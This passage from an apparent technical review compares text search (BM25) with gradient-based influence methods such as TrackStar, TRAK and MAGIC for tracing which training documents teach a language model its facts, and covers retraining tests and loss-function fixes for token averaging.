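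The order reversed for invented facts, with TracIn reaching 1.00 and BM25 0.88. These facts were about entities with names such as "entity-4", which also appeared in forms such as "IV-entity", and the varied names made BM25's word matching less useful. The invented facts also avoided a form of saturation. If a model already knows a fact before fine-tuning, its loss and gradient on that fact are near zero, which leaves TracIn with almost no signal.

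Text search still finds the training examples that support real facts better than gradient scores do. In *DATE-LM* (2025), the top 50 results from the text search method BM25 included 78% of the supporting examples for a model with 1 billion parameters, while those from the best gradient score included 23%. Text search is also much faster. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and trillions of training tokens in real time. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model learned the answer from it.

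#### Stating a fact and changing an answer

Chang and colleagues tested the two properties separately. They used another language model to judge whether a passage states the fact. To check whether the passage changes the answer, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured the change in the right answer's probability. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each question.

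| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Change in the answer's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Text embeddings | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but worse at finding passages that change the answer. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, a training step on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while a step on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90, so the two goals differ even with perfect retrieval. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also reports that a gradient method beats BM25 when results are measured by the change in the model's probabilities.

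The further-training test favours gradient scores because the dot product estimates the effect of a further training step. The test also measures what a passage adds at the end of training, which may differ from what the model first learned from it. If the model learned a fact from a sentence early on, another step on that sentence may add little.

Some influential passages make an answer more likely without stating the fact. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. For a model's incorrect answer that "Présent" is an English word, one of the top passages repeated a notice that a page was "only available in English and All Languages". Other top passages are retrieval errors, such as a podcast about comics for a question about where Cadillac was founded. Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact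 more often as models grew and trained for longer.

### Retraining without the documents

A more direct test is to remove documents and retrain the model. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with a small model trained on Wikipedia. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that named both its subject and its object. If either was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that named it alone. They then trained a second model on the remaining text.

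The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported, meaning that it ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. The second model failed on 261 of those. It still got about 60% right despite the removal, perhaps because it could guess them from other patterns or because the filter had missed some names. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the 261 failures may be due to chance.

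They then computed influence scores for the 261 facts. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, only 19% named both the subject and the object, and 66% named just one. A sentence that mentions only Paris could still have influence by making "Paris" a more likely answer in general. But 22% of the sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high scores to the scaling to length 1, which stops long pages from dominating but gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

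Leaving out one document at a time is a poor test for common facts. If fifty pages state that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing all fifty might erase the fact from the model.

Retraining the model without each document in turn is also impractical. The MAGIC method estimates the effect of removing each document by backpropagating through the entire training run instead of only through the finished model. Its scores can depend on the order of the training documents, so *Small edits, large models* (2026) repeated the calculation for five random orders.

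### How document scores lose the evidence

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why gradient scores miss documents that state a fact. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. As they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share recovered by *TRAK* (2023), an earlier gradient method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, still worked well because each function had a unique name.

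They trace the failures to averaging. A document's score combines all its tokens, but only a few of them carry the fact. The standard training loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

Once training has raised the probability of "Dublin" in a document to 0.99, the factor $1 - p$ is only 0.01, so the token that completes the fact contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

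Yu and colleagues replaced the standard loss with the log-odds on the right of the formula, which removes the factor $1-p$, and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact and many decoys worded like the question, the dot product found 1% of the right documents without these changes, 35% with the new loss alone, 30% with the top-token scoring alone, and 100% with both.

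The improvement also held for real facts in a retraining test, which measures influence instead of matching text. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%, and the two changes together increased the drop for the dot product from 7% to 23%. Choosing the top tokens made little difference in this test, so the evidence is stronger for the new loss.

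Gradient scores can also match the form of an answer instead of its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured text. After a correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with about 0 for the same benchmark in different kinds of format. A multiple-choice question about Ireland's capital could therefore have a gradient more like that of a multiple-choice question about arithmetic than that of a true-or-false question about Dublin. These results concern fine-tuning examples, where the gradient comes only from the answer, so they may not apply to ordinary web pages.
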